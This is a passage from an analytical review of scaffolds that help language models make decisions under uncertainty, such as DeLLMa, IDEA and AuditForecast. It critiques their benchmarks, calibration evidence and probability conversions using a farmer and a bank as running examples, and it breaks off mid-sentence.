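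This approach works only if the factors cover everything relevant. To find them, the model describes twenty situations that would lead to an outcome and summarises them as factors. It then checks that each factor helps to separate the outcomes and that no relevant information is missing. He and colleagues asked three credit analysts to list factors independently. The analysts listed nine and the model listed seven, and six factors appeared on both lists. The model missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor.

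Next, the model rates how likely the outcome is for different combinations of factors, on a seven-phrase scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It rates every combination if there are no more than 256, and a random 256 otherwise. Code needs numbers to fit a formula to these ratings, but it doesn't know what number each phrase stands for. IDEA estimates both together in a loop:

1. Start with a table from psychological research, in which "likely" might stand for 75%.
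2. For each combination, average the phrase's number with the formula's current prediction. If the model answered "likely" and the formula predicts 65%, the average is about 70%.
3. Refit the formula to these averages.
4. Reset each phrase to the average for all the combinations that received it, within limits that keep the phrases in order.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until almost nothing changes.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation. He and colleagues describe the resulting probabilities as calibrated, but the procedure never uses real outcomes. It makes the phrases agree with the formula, which does not ensure that events rated at 70% happen 70% of the time. A formula and a phrase table could also agree at several different levels, so the starting table and the limits still influence the numbers.

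The formula is a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the factors that are present and converts the total into a probability. Some pairs of factors have an extra weight when both are present. In a credit example, stable employment has a weight of 1.82, which multiplies the odds of approval (the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection) by about 6.2. If the applicant also has an acceptable debt ratio, an extra weight of 0.62 raises this multiplier to about 11.5, leaving aside any other pairs. Averaged over all combinations, stable employment adds 28 percentage points to the probability of approval. A user can change a weight directly or require one factor to have, say, twice the effect of another.

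For a new application, the model marks each factor as present, absent or undetermined. It then fills in the undetermined ones fifty times, and code averages the formula's predictions. Since the model fills them in together, when it gives an applicant a high income it will usually also give them stable employment. DeLLMa cannot reproduce such links because it treats the factors as independent.

IDEA builds on BIRD, which Yu Feng and colleagues published in 2025. BIRD also has a model rate likelihoods in words and combines them through factors. According to He and colleagues, BIRD converts the words with a fixed table and assumes that the factors are independent, and IDEA changes both of these features.

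Liu and colleagues ask the model only for verbal ratings and rankings, so He and colleagues misdescribe DeLLMa when they criticise it for relying on language models to produce "precise numerical utilities". The objections to BIRD would have applied better, because DeLLMa also uses a fixed table and assumes independence.

IDEA has no utility function and selects the more likely of two outcomes. This is the threshold rule set at 50%, which is right only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it gains on a good one should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. Someone could apply that threshold to IDEA's output, but in the loan example the output is the probability of approval, not of repayment. A model's estimate of the probability of approval may already reflect the loss from a default, and the threshold would then count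 that loss twice.

### Recording only the forecast

AuditForecast deals only with the probability of a single yes-or-no event and leaves the utility and the choice to its user. Cao, Du and colleagues (*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, 2026) designed it for agents, language models that can search the web and run code. These agents often collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability without showing how they derived it.

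An AuditForecast agent first looks for a suitable statistical model, searches for the inputs it requires and runs code to calculate a base probability. For a question about a share price, it usually assumes a standard bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of the price and takes the spread from option prices or past movements. It then looks for relevant facts that the statistical model leaves out and gives each one an odds multiplier, above 1 if the fact favours yes and below 1 if it favours no:

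final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

Suppose rainfall records give the farmer a 30% chance of drought, or odds of 3 to 7. A seasonal outlook for dry weather has a multiplier of 2, and a recent wet month has a multiplier of 0.75. Multiplying the odds by both gives 4.5 to 7, or a probability of about 39%. This is below her switch point of 43%, so she plants avocados. She would change to pears if the multiplier for the outlook were above about 2.3, so she has a specific number to dispute.

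This calculation follows Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on evidence, if each multiplier is correct and the facts are independent given the outcome. The agent therefore checks that no fact is already counted in the base probability, and merges or drops facts that share a cause. The final report lists the base calculation, the evidence for each fact and its multiplier.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, taken from Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people bet on events, and from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. The set for GPT-5.4, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, had 831 questions. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

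| Questions | Search and prose | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| FutureX | 0.127 | 0.092 | No figure |

Two cheaper models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-flash, also improved with AuditForecast, but neither beat the market on Kalshi. GPT-5.4-mini barely improved on FutureX, from 0.122 to 0.121.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098 (lower is better) and adding the multipliers improved this only to 0.094, while two specialised forecasting models scored about 0.124. In a smaller test on 37 events, letting the agent combine the facts in prose worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, but with so few events that difference could be chance.

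Cao and colleagues also used the reports to look for the causes of errors. For questions about share prices, another language model reconstructed what had happened after each forecast. It rated 73% of the multipliers as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, with more overstated than understated. These figures are rough because they depend on a language model's judgement in hindsight.

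One omission is easier to verify. News about a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in share prices around 22 April 2026. The agent's search summaries often mentioned it, but only about half of the forecasts included a related factor. In the other forecasts, the calculation left out a fact that the agent may well have found, much as the farmer's calculation left out water rationing.

The following table compares all the designs.

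| Design | Explicit probabilities | Explicit utility | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa | Yes, from verbal ratings | Yes, from the model's rankings | Code |
| UtilityMax | Yes, but the model need not display them | Yes, a formula that a person writes | The model |
| DecisionFlow | Only as some entries in the attribute table | Yes, a weighted sum of attribute scores | The model, in the medical task |
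| BIRD | Yes, from verbal ratings and a fixed table | No | Code |
| IDEA | Yes, from verbal ratings and a fitted formula | No, it selects the likelier outcome | Code |
| LAMDA | Yes, as part of the diagram | Yes, as part of the diagram | No detail in the abstract |
| AuditForecast | Yes, a base probability and odds multipliers | No | Code for the base probability, a fixed formula for the updates |

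## Do scaffolds choose better than the model alone?

In most published comparisons, scaffolds choose better than the model alone. But there are few such comparisons, the scaffolds' designers ran nearly all of them, and the best-known test provides much less information than you would expect from its 120 problems.

### DeLLMa's original tests

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two sets of 120 problems, with models from 2023 and 2024. In the fruit problems, the farmer chooses among two to seven fruits using the September 2021 report. The correct answer is the fruit whose price multiplied by yield was highest in 2022. In the stock problems, an investor sees 24 monthly prices for each of two to seven investments, drawn from six companies (such as Nvidia and Disney) and a fund that tracks the US market. She buys one on 1 December 2023 and sells it on 29 December. The correct answer is the investment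 with the highest return between those dates.

The simplest rival method is to ask GPT-4 directly. Another is to ask it five times and take the most common answer. A third uses the three-step chain of thought without DeLLMa's calculation. The table gives the GPT-4 scores listed by Chen and colleagues, and the costs Liu and colleagues give for a problem with four fruits.

| Method | Fruit | Stocks | Calls to the model | Prompt text (direct question = 1) |
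|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 27.5% | 27.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Most common of five answers | 27.5% | 25.8% | 5 | 5 |
| Three-step chain of thought | 38.3% | 23.3% | 3 | 4 |
| DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 10 | 42 |
| DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% | 10 | 42 |

The three-step method is the most useful comparison because the model estimates likelihoods but still makes the choice itself. The method gained 11 percentage points on fruit and lost 4 on stocks, so writing down likelihoods did little by itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DeLLMa's fruit prompt supplies the factors, while under the three-step method the model has to come up with its own. The printed three-step prompt also has the model estimate how likely each factor is to occur "within a month", which suits the stock problems but not a farmer planning for next year.

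Asking GPT-4 the same question five times didn't help because it nearly always gave the same answer. Liu and colleagues found that it often did so even when they made its output much more random. Extra attempts are therefore unlikely to explain DeLLMa's advantage.

DeLLMa also outscored o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. DeLLMa's best scores, with 64 states per action, were 73.3% on fruit and 64.2% on stocks, while o1-preview scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. The costs were similar, at $0.09 to $0.37 per problem for DeLLMa and $0.21 for o1-preview.

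Liu and colleagues keep this comparison out of their main results because it changes both the model and the method. Testing whether a reasoning model benefits from the scaffold would require running DeLLMa on that model.

### One ranking behind 120 problems

Each set of problems uses all 120 subsets of two or more items from a group of seven. The seven fruits have a single order in the 2022 figures, so anyone who knew that order would get all 120 problems right by picking the highest-ranked fruit available. The stock problems work the same way, with returns from a single month.

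The winning fruit appears in 63 of the 120 problems, once with each combination of one or more of the other six fruits (2^6 − 1). Someone who chose it whenever it was available would get at least 63 answers right, or 52.5%. If they guessed in the other 57 problems, they could expect about 82 correct answers, or 69%. Guessing in all 120 would give about 36, or 30%.

A single ranking mistake can lower accuracy just as much. A method that ranks the fruits correctly except for swapping the top two fails on the 32 problems that contain both and gets the other 88 right, for an accuracy of 73.3%, the same as DeLLMa's best score. A method that always prefers the worst fruit fails on all 63 problems that include it.

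This may explain why the rival methods often did worse than guessing when there were many options, a result that Liu and colleagues call surprising. They think that with these methods the model echoes the tone of the report and does not work through what would happen if conditions changed, whereas DeLLMa makes it consider specific states. They may be right, but one mistaken belief about which fruit would earn the most could produce the same pattern.

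The next table converts Chen and colleagues' percentages for each problem size into numbers of correct answers. The fourth column gives the expected score of someone who knows only the winner and guesses when it isn't available.

| Options | Problems | Guessing | Knows only the winner | GPT-4 directly, fruit | DeLLMa-Pairs, fruit | DeLLMa-Pairs, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
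| 3 | 35 | 11.7 | 21.7 | 14 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 35 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 6 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 0 | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 120 | 36.4 | 82.3 | 33 | 84 | 74 |

When choosing between two stocks, DeLLMa-Pairs did only slightly better than a coin toss. It got seven of the eight largest problems right, but seven of those eight include the winning stock, so a single good pick could account for much of its score.

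On the fruit problems, by contrast, DeLLMa-Pairs got 19 of 21 right when there were two fruits to choose from, but only one of eight when there were six or seven. With five fruits, DeLLMa got 16 right and GPT-4 alone got none, which fits Liu and colleagues' claim that DeLLMa's advantage is greatest when there are many options. The results for six and seven fruits don't fit that claim.

Smaller models give another reason for caution. When asked directly in Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.3% on fruit but only 31.7% on stocks, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% on stocks. GPT-4 scored 27.5% on both. Models with seven or eight billion parameters are unlikely to reason about uncertainty twice as well as GPT-4. Qwen got six of the seven six-fruit problems and the one seven-fruit problem right, which would happen if it favoured the winning fruit for any reason.

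If the 120 problems were independent, the margin of error around a score of 73.3% would be about 8 percentage points. Because they all depend on the same seven outcomes, the true margin is much wider.

### Judging a decision by one outcome

Even with more items, a single year would be a weak test. One of the printed problems is a choice between apples and grapefruit. By the 2021 figures, apples earned $4,636 an acre and grapefruit about $11,117. GPT-4 calculated both amounts and chose grapefruit. Apples earned more in 2022, so GPT-4's answer is scored as wrong and DeLLMa's choice of apples as right.

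Liu and colleagues present this as a failure of the direct method, and they fairly criticize GPT-4 for assuming that a grapefruit price raised by extreme weather would last. But for apples to win, a gap of 2.4 to 1 had to disappear within a year, and the printed part of DeLLMa's explanation doesn't compare earnings per acre. We can't tell from one harvest whether the choice of apples was foresight or luck.

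In the farmer's original table, avocados are the better choice at a 30% chance of drought, by 76 to 67. If a drought then occurs, pears do better, and a scaffold that greatly overstated the chance of drought, and so chose pears, would beat one that had it right. After a single year, the worse policy has a 30% chance of looking better. Over 15 independent years, droughts would outnumber normal years only about 5% of the time, so a comparison would usually favour the better policy.

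Accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose the chance of drought is 45%. Pears now have the higher expected utility, by 65.5 to 64, but avocados still do better in the 55% of years without a drought. A farmer who always planted avocados would be right more often but earn less on average. Judging her choices by accuracy in effect moves her switch point from 43% to 50%.

Liu and colleagues partly address this by also reporting how much each choice earned as a share of what the best available option earned. DeLLMa-Pairs and DeLLMa-Top1 lead on this measure too for the fruit decisions. But the measure still relies on one year's prices and yields, and it leaves out the cost of growing each fruit, although the prompt asks the model to maximise profit.

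### How much the forecasts contributed

An expected-utility scaffold should choose worse if its forecasts are replaced with uninformative ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on the fruit problems by giving every value of a factor the same probability. In one further test they removed a factor at random, and in another they added redundant and unrepresentative factors. They used 16 states per action in these tests, which is probably why GPT-4's baseline is 60.0% here rather than 73.3%.

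| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Equal probabilities | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Unhelpful factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

With equal probabilities in place of their own forecasts, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 each got two fewer of the 120 problems right. Anthropic's Claude 3 got ten fewer right, which left it close to guessing. This is odd, because Claude's forecasts were the least accurate of the three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect Claude's weaker performance with DeLLMa in general.

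The DeLLMa paper interprets the GPT-4 and Gemini results as a sign that the method is robust to poor forecasts. The results also suggest that the forecasts contributed little to these two models' scores, probably in part because the conversion table keeps probabilities fairly close together. If the ranking prompts still listed the original likelihood ratings, the forecasts could also have influenced the rankings.

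More than two choices may have changed, since a net loss of two problems could include new successes that offset some of the new mistakes. Even so, most of GPT-4's improvement over a direct question must have come from something other than the probabilities, possibly the supplied list of factors, the comparison of specific outcomes, or the averaging of many comparisons. This matters to an auditor because the probabilities look like the easiest part of the record to dispute, but they may not be what improved the choices.

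### DeLLMa and DecisionFlow with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues ran DeLLMa again with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, when they tested DecisionFlow.

| Method, with GPT-4o | Fruit | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| DeLLMa-Pairs | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa-Top1 | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| DecisionFlow | 76.7% | 64.7% |

With GPT-4, DeLLMa-Pairs scored 70.0% on fruit and 61.7% on stocks. With GPT-4o, it did much worse than GPT-4o alone on fruit and only somewhat better on stocks. If the result is right, DeLLMa's advantage depends heavily on the model and can disappear with a better one.

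But Chen and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason than DeLLMa's designers to make DeLLMa perform well. They don't explain the drop in their discussion. The rankings could change if the prompt suited either GPT-4 or GPT-4o better than the other, or if the model's output was misread. Because all the fruit problems share one ranking, a single changed judgement about the top fruit could also account for much of the difference.

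Their tables also contain at least one error. GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score on fruit is 56.7% in one place and 31.7% in another. The lower score's breakdown by number of options is identical to the one for stocks, so someone probably copied the wrong row. This is a reason to want another re-run of DeLLMa, though it doesn't show that this one is wrong.

DecisionFlow's own results on these problems are consistently high, at 74.5% on fruit and 65.6% on stocks with GPT-4. But the fruit results depend on how many factors the method keeps. With GPT-4o, it scored 76.7% when it kept the three strongest factors, 52.5% when it kept two, and 59.2% when it kept all of them. If Chen and colleagues chose three because it worked best on these same problems, the 76.7% overstates how well the method would do on new ones.

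DecisionFlow also reports results with parts of the method removed. Without the scoring step and the cut-off, GPT-4o fell from 76.7% to 18.3% on fruit, which is worse than guessing. On stocks it fell only from 64.7% to 60.8%, still far above the 26.7% it scored when asked directly. So the explicit weights seem to matter a great deal on fruit, while most of the gain on stocks comes from the earlier steps, which organise the information.

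The medical tasks instead test whether a model follows an instruction, such as to decide with high fairness or low risk aversion. GPT-4o wrote variations on 62 older cases, and the researchers selected 200 of the variations by hand. The next table gives its accuracy on those 200.

| Method, with GPT-4o | "High" instruction | "Low" instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 88.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
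| Chain of thought | 87.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| Most common of several answers | 89.0% | 49.5% | 69.3% |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% | 79.3% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the "low" instructions, such as to give less weight to fairness, which go against the model's default tendencies. With GPT-4, DecisionFlow raised accuracy on the "low" instructions from about 15% to 55%, but lowered it on the "high" ones from 85.5% to 77.7%. Writing down the weights seems to help a model pursue a goal that it would otherwise partly ignore. That is useful, but these cases have no uncertain outcome that could show whether the decision was good.

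### UtilityMax on film recommendations

Marom's test of UtilityMax used more recent models and many separate outcomes. It drew on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Marom gave the model the first 100 films a user rated and asked it to recommend ten of the next 50 the user watched. A recommendation counted as a hit if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user gave it at least four stars out of five. Marom selected 20 users at random from those with at least five such films among the 50 and ran every prompt 20 times for each user.

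In the "basic" prompt, the user is in the mood for comedy and romance films. In the "harsh" prompt, the user wants only those genres and the model must not suggest anything else. The UtilityMax prompt contains Marom's product formula instead. In the table, the first number is the average number of hits in ten recommendations. The number in brackets is NDCG, a ranking score with a maximum of 1 that gives more credit for hits near the top of the list.

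| Model | Basic | Harsh | UtilityMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 (0.570) | 4.2 (0.559) | 4.7 (0.664) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.3 (0.739) | 5.2 (0.712) | 5.8 (0.788) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 (0.575) | 4.5 (0.601) | 5.0 (0.667) |

With every model, UtilityMax produced lists with about half a matching film more, on average, than the better of the two ordinary prompts. The improvement in the ranking score was statistically significant in all six comparisons (p < 0.01), even though the test treats each user as a single observation. Ten hits were not always possible, since a user with only five matching films could get at most five.

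The improvement may not come from calculating expected utility. In the ordinary prompts, "comedy and romance" can mean films that are both, or a selection that includes some of each. The formula removes this ambiguity, but a plain sentence asking for films that are each both a comedy and a romance might have achieved much of the same gain. The UtilityMax prompt also tells the model to generate candidates and consider each criterion separately, which an ordinary prompt could do too.

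Marom also cautions that GPT-5.4 may have seen MovieLens data in training, which could explain its high scores with all three prompts. He adds that a model that can't estimate the separate quantities well might do worse with the formula than without it, but he leaves that possibility for later work.

### IDEA on shares, loans and common sense

He et al. tested IDEA on five sets of questions with two possible answers, more than 8,000 cases in total, so the results don't depend on a single ranking. Their largest model was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3-32B. The table compares IDEA with the same model when it states a probability directly, and with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, using a chain of thought.

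| Data set | Subject | Qwen-3-32B, stated probability | Qwen-3-32B with IDEA | GPT-5.2, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGDATA22 | Share price movements | 58.8% | 69.3% | 67.8% |
| German Credit | Creditworthiness | 63.0% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| COMMON2SENSE | Common sense | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| PLASMA | Planning everyday procedures | 81.1% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| TODAY | Reasoning about time | 70.3% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
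| Average | | 73.2% | 78.6% | 77.9% |

The comparison within Qwen is more informative because only the method changes. IDEA added 5.4 percentage points on average and over 10 on share prices, where the model alone had been only slightly better than guessing. Smaller versions of Qwen gained much less, with 1.5 points at eight billion parameters and 0.2 at four billion. IDEA takes its factors and judgements from the model, so it may help less when a weak model supplies poor ones.

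Qwen with IDEA beat GPT-5.2 by 0.7 points, a result He and colleagues emphasise, but the comparison favours IDEA because GPT-5.2 answered only with a chain of thought. Every size of Qwen was less accurate with a chain of thought than when it simply stated a probability, by more than 5 points for the largest, so GPT-5.2 might also have done better without one. He and colleagues also did not report running IDEA on GPT-5.2, so their results don't show whether a strong model would gain anything from the method.

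He and colleagues tested IDEA with individual components removed or simplified. Qwen-3-32B averaged 71.0% without the extra weights for pairs of factors, 71.8% with a fixed table for the likelihood phrases, and 71.8% when IDEA filled in undetermined factors without drawing joint samples from the model. All three versions did worse than the model did with no scaffold, when it achieved 73.2% by stating a probability. He and colleagues conclude that every component is necessary, but the results also suggest that IDEA's improvement may be sensitive to details of its design.

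Only the share and credit questions resemble the decisions people want scaffolds for, and even on those, both kinds of mistake lower the score equally.

### Missing comparisons

I found no re-run of these scaffolds by a team without a competing method of its own. I also found no test of a current reasoning model on the same uncertain decisions with and without a full expected-utility scaffold, though either may exist. Marom's experiment comes closest to such a test, but it concerns film recommendations and leaves the arithmetic to the model.

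Running DeLLMa's existing problems on newer models would not fill this gap. Liu and colleagues chose share prices from December 2023 to keep the answers out of GPT-4's training data, but current models may well have learned those prices and the 2022 fruit figures in training. A model that has memorized which share rose the most can pick it without forecasting, with or without a scaffold.

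## Are the stated probabilities good enough to calculate with?

The farmer should plant avocados if the chance of drought is below 43%. When a model forecasts a 30% chance, she can rely on that choice only if the model's forecasts are rarely more than 13 percentage points too low. Checking this requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

### Calibration error and log loss

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts by their stated probability and finds the gap in each group between that probability and how often the events happened. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts:

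| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 percentage points, usually written as 0.08.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose droughts occur in 30% of years. One forecaster says 30% every year. Another says 90% in a quarter of the years and 10% in the rest, and droughts occur at exactly those rates. Both have a calibration error of zero. But a farmer who uses the first forecast always plants avocados and gets an average utility of 76, while one who uses the second switches to pears when the forecast is 90% and averages about 84.

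Log loss does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. An outcome rated at 90% adds 0.11 to the total before averaging, one rated at 50% adds 0.69, and one rated at 1% adds 4.61, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The first forecaster averages 0.61 and the second 0.33.

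### DeLLMa's forecasts

Liu and colleagues labelled by hand what had happened to the factors in the fruit problems and scored three models' forecasts against those labels. The last row of the table gives the calculated score for a forecaster who assigns equal probability to all three values of every factor.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.062 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.064 | 1.09 |
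| Claude 3 | 0.142 | 1.20 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 1.10 |

Exactly one of a factor's three values comes true, so a forecast of one third for each is perfectly calibrated over the full set of values. Its log loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the published figures are averages per factor, which seems likely from their size, GPT-4 and Gemini did about as well as this forecast, which uses no information about the factor, and Claude did worse.

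Liu and colleagues call the calibration of all three models reasonable. That is fair for GPT-4 and Gemini, but reasonable calibration doesn't show that their forecasts were informative. Replacing the forecasts with equal probabilities barely changed the scaffold's accuracy with these two models, which is consistent with the forecasts adding little information. The test is small, since the printed prompt has only sixteen factors and the outcomes come from a single year. The models are also old, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

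### Forecasts of events in 2026

The AuditForecast experiments provide more current results. The table shows GPT-5.4's Brier scores by subject on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

| Questions | Search and prose | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, shares | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.127 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.158 |
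| Polymarket, sports | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.254 |
| Kalshi, finance | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 0.128 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| Kalshi, sports | 0.226 | 0.212 | 0.226 |

On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 did no better than always forecasting 50%. Neither did the betting market, so the matches may have been hard to predict. A Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect to score 0.25 on events with a true probability of 50%, compared with 0.09 on events at 90%. Comparing a forecaster with the market price is therefore a better test of skill than the raw score, and by that standard GPT-5.4 is a good forecaster of share prices, with or without the scaffold.

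How far this carries over to other subjects is less clear. On entertainment questions, GPT-5.4 did worse than the market when it searched and argued in prose. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.186 with the same prose method and 0.156 with the scaffold, against 0.107 for the market. Share-price questions suit a model that can look up option prices and put them into a standard formula, which isn't possible for questions such as the size of next year's avocado harvest.

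Forecast quality can also depend on how much the model reasons. Cao and colleagues varied GPT-5.4's reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions. At the lowest setting, its forecasts from search and prose became much worse, while AuditForecast's stayed fairly stable.

Brier scores combine calibration with informativeness, so these results don't show whether events that GPT-5.4 rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. A scaffold depends on that calibration because it multiplies the 70% by a utility.

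### Asking the same question twice

A stated probability also varies from one run to the next. Yamin and colleagues gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition five times per patient. They used 200 cases from each of four medical data sets, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in infants. The first column of numbers shows the typical spread (standard deviation) of the repeated answers.

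| Model | Spread across repeats | Difference after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 points | 7.0 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Llama-4 Scout | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |

For the last column, the researchers added a statement that they would score the answer by its squared error, a rule under which an honest probability is the best answer. This shouldn't change what a model believes about the patient. For three of the models, the added statement changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did, but Llama's answers moved by more than 20 points.

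If the farmer's model varied as much, with answers spread around 30% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, about one run in eleven would give a chance of drought above 43% and select pears. Averaging five runs would make this very rare, but it would remove only the random part of the error. If the model's typical answer is 30% and the correct one is 50%, the average will still be about 30%.

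### Words or numbers?

DeLLMa and IDEA avoid asking the model for numbers. He et al. argue that models use phrases such as "likely" more consistently than numbers, because their training text contains many such phrases and few precise probabilities.

Their evidence covers only half of this claim. They took 7,680 pairs of cases in which one case had all the favourable factors of the other and at least one more. In 87.6% of pairs, the model rated the outcome at least as likely in the better case. This figure ranged from 80.8% for the smallest model on share prices to 94.2% for the largest model on common sense. The test counts ties as successes, so a model that answered "likely" every time would score 100%. In the other 12.4%, the model rated the outcome less likely in the better case. They did not ask for numbers, so the test can't show that words are more consistent than numbers.

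Another of their experiments comes closer to a comparison, using 500 pairs of conditions from the common-sense questions. People judged whether one condition in each pair supports an outcome more strongly or both support it equally. The model gives a probability for each condition separately, and the two probabilities should reproduce the human judgement. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. Guessing scores 0.333.

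| Method, with Qwen-3-32B | F1 |
|---|---|
| Number stated directly | 0.387 |
| BIRD (words, fixed table) | 0.521 |
| IDEA with a fixed table | 0.632 |
| IDEA with its fitted table | 0.693 |

GPT-5.2 scored only 0.402 when it stated numbers after a chain of thought. The methods that use words instead of numbers do much better, but they also break the question into factors, so the improvement may have little to do with the words. Asking the same model the same question in both formats would be a clean test.

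The two versions of IDEA differ only in how they convert words to numbers, and the fitted table adds 6.1 points. (The paper's introduction gives the loss without it as 6.8 points of F1, but in the results 6.8 points is the loss in accuracy.)

#### What "likely" is worth

A scaffold that has a model answer in words such as "likely" must convert them to numbers before it can calculate, and He and colleagues give two different conversion tables. "Likely" means 75% in the table that IDEA starts from and 85% in the fixed table they use for comparison. They attribute both tables to earlier research on how people use these phrases.

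Take again the bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it gains on a good one, and say the amounts are $4,000 and $1,000. If the model rates repayment as "likely", the expected result of lending is

- at 75%: 0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 4,000 = −$250
- at 85%: 0.85 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 4,000 = +$250

The bank should refuse the loan under the first table and grant it under the second, although the model's judgement is the same, because the bank's threshold of 80% lies between the two meanings of "likely". A bank with a threshold of 60% would make the same decision under either table.

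DeLLMa's "likely" is even harder to interpret, because its probability depends on how the factor's other values are rated. With three values per factor, "likely" can mean anything from 29%, if the other two are "very likely", to 71%, if both are "very unlikely". A reader who sees only the word can't tell which side of a threshold the probability falls on.

Occasional errors in the ratings matter less for IDEA than for DeLLMa, because IDEA fits its formula to as many as 256 ratings. DeLLMa rates each value once, so an error goes directly into the probabilities. In a test of IDEA with Qwen-3-8B, He and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of the ratings with a neighbouring phrase, which lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average. Replacing 30% lowered it by about 7 points.

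### When two risks come together

Even if every individual probability is right, the calculation can combine them wrongly, because the separate probabilities of two events don't determine how likely both are to happen. Suppose a drought and a fall in fruit prices each have a 50% chance. The chance of both is 25% (0.5 × 0.5) if they are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and zero if one rules out the other.

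This doesn't always affect the decision. If each event costs the farmer 40 and both together cost 80, her expected loss is 40 whether or not the events are linked. The link matters when both events together cost more than the sum of their separate costs. Suppose she can survive either event alone, but both together would bankrupt her and cost her 100, and full insurance against that loss costs 30. The insurance isn't worth buying if the events are independent, because the expected loss is 25, but it is worth buying if they always coincide, because the expected loss is then 50.

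The gap widens with more factors. If five events each have a probability of 50%, the chance that all five happen is about 3% if they are independent and 50% if they always coincide. DeLLMa treats sixteen factors as independent, including the yields of seven fruits that grow in the same state under the same weather. So it will rarely sample a year in which all seven harvests fail, even if a severe drought would make that quite likely.

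AuditForecast has a similar problem when it multiplies odds. Suppose the farmer starts from a 30% chance of drought, and the agent finds a seasonal outlook that multiplies the odds by 1.5. The probability rises to 39%, and she still plants avocados. If the agent also finds a news article based on the same outlook and counts it as a second fact, the probability rises to 49% and she switches to pears.

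IDEA addresses this by having the model fill in all the undetermined factors together, fifty times. If the model treats drought and falling prices as always occurring together, about 25 of the fifty completions will contain both and about 25 neither, so the calculation will put the chance of both at about 50%. With only fifty draws, this estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the frequencies reflect what the model tends to write, which may not match how often the events coincide in the world.

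It is unclear from the published results how much this remedy helps. In the comparison version, He and colleagues assigned each undetermined factor once, at random, with a 50% chance if they had no other information. This removes the links between factors, but also the averaging over fifty completions and the model's estimate of how likely each factor is. A fairer comparison would remove only the links and keep the model's estimate for each factor.

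### Do the probabilities agree with one another?

Some errors show up without waiting for any outcome, because probabilities have to fit together. Suppose a model puts the chance of a dry winter at 40%. It puts the chance of drought at 60% after a dry winter and 20% after a wet one. Its overall chance of drought should then be

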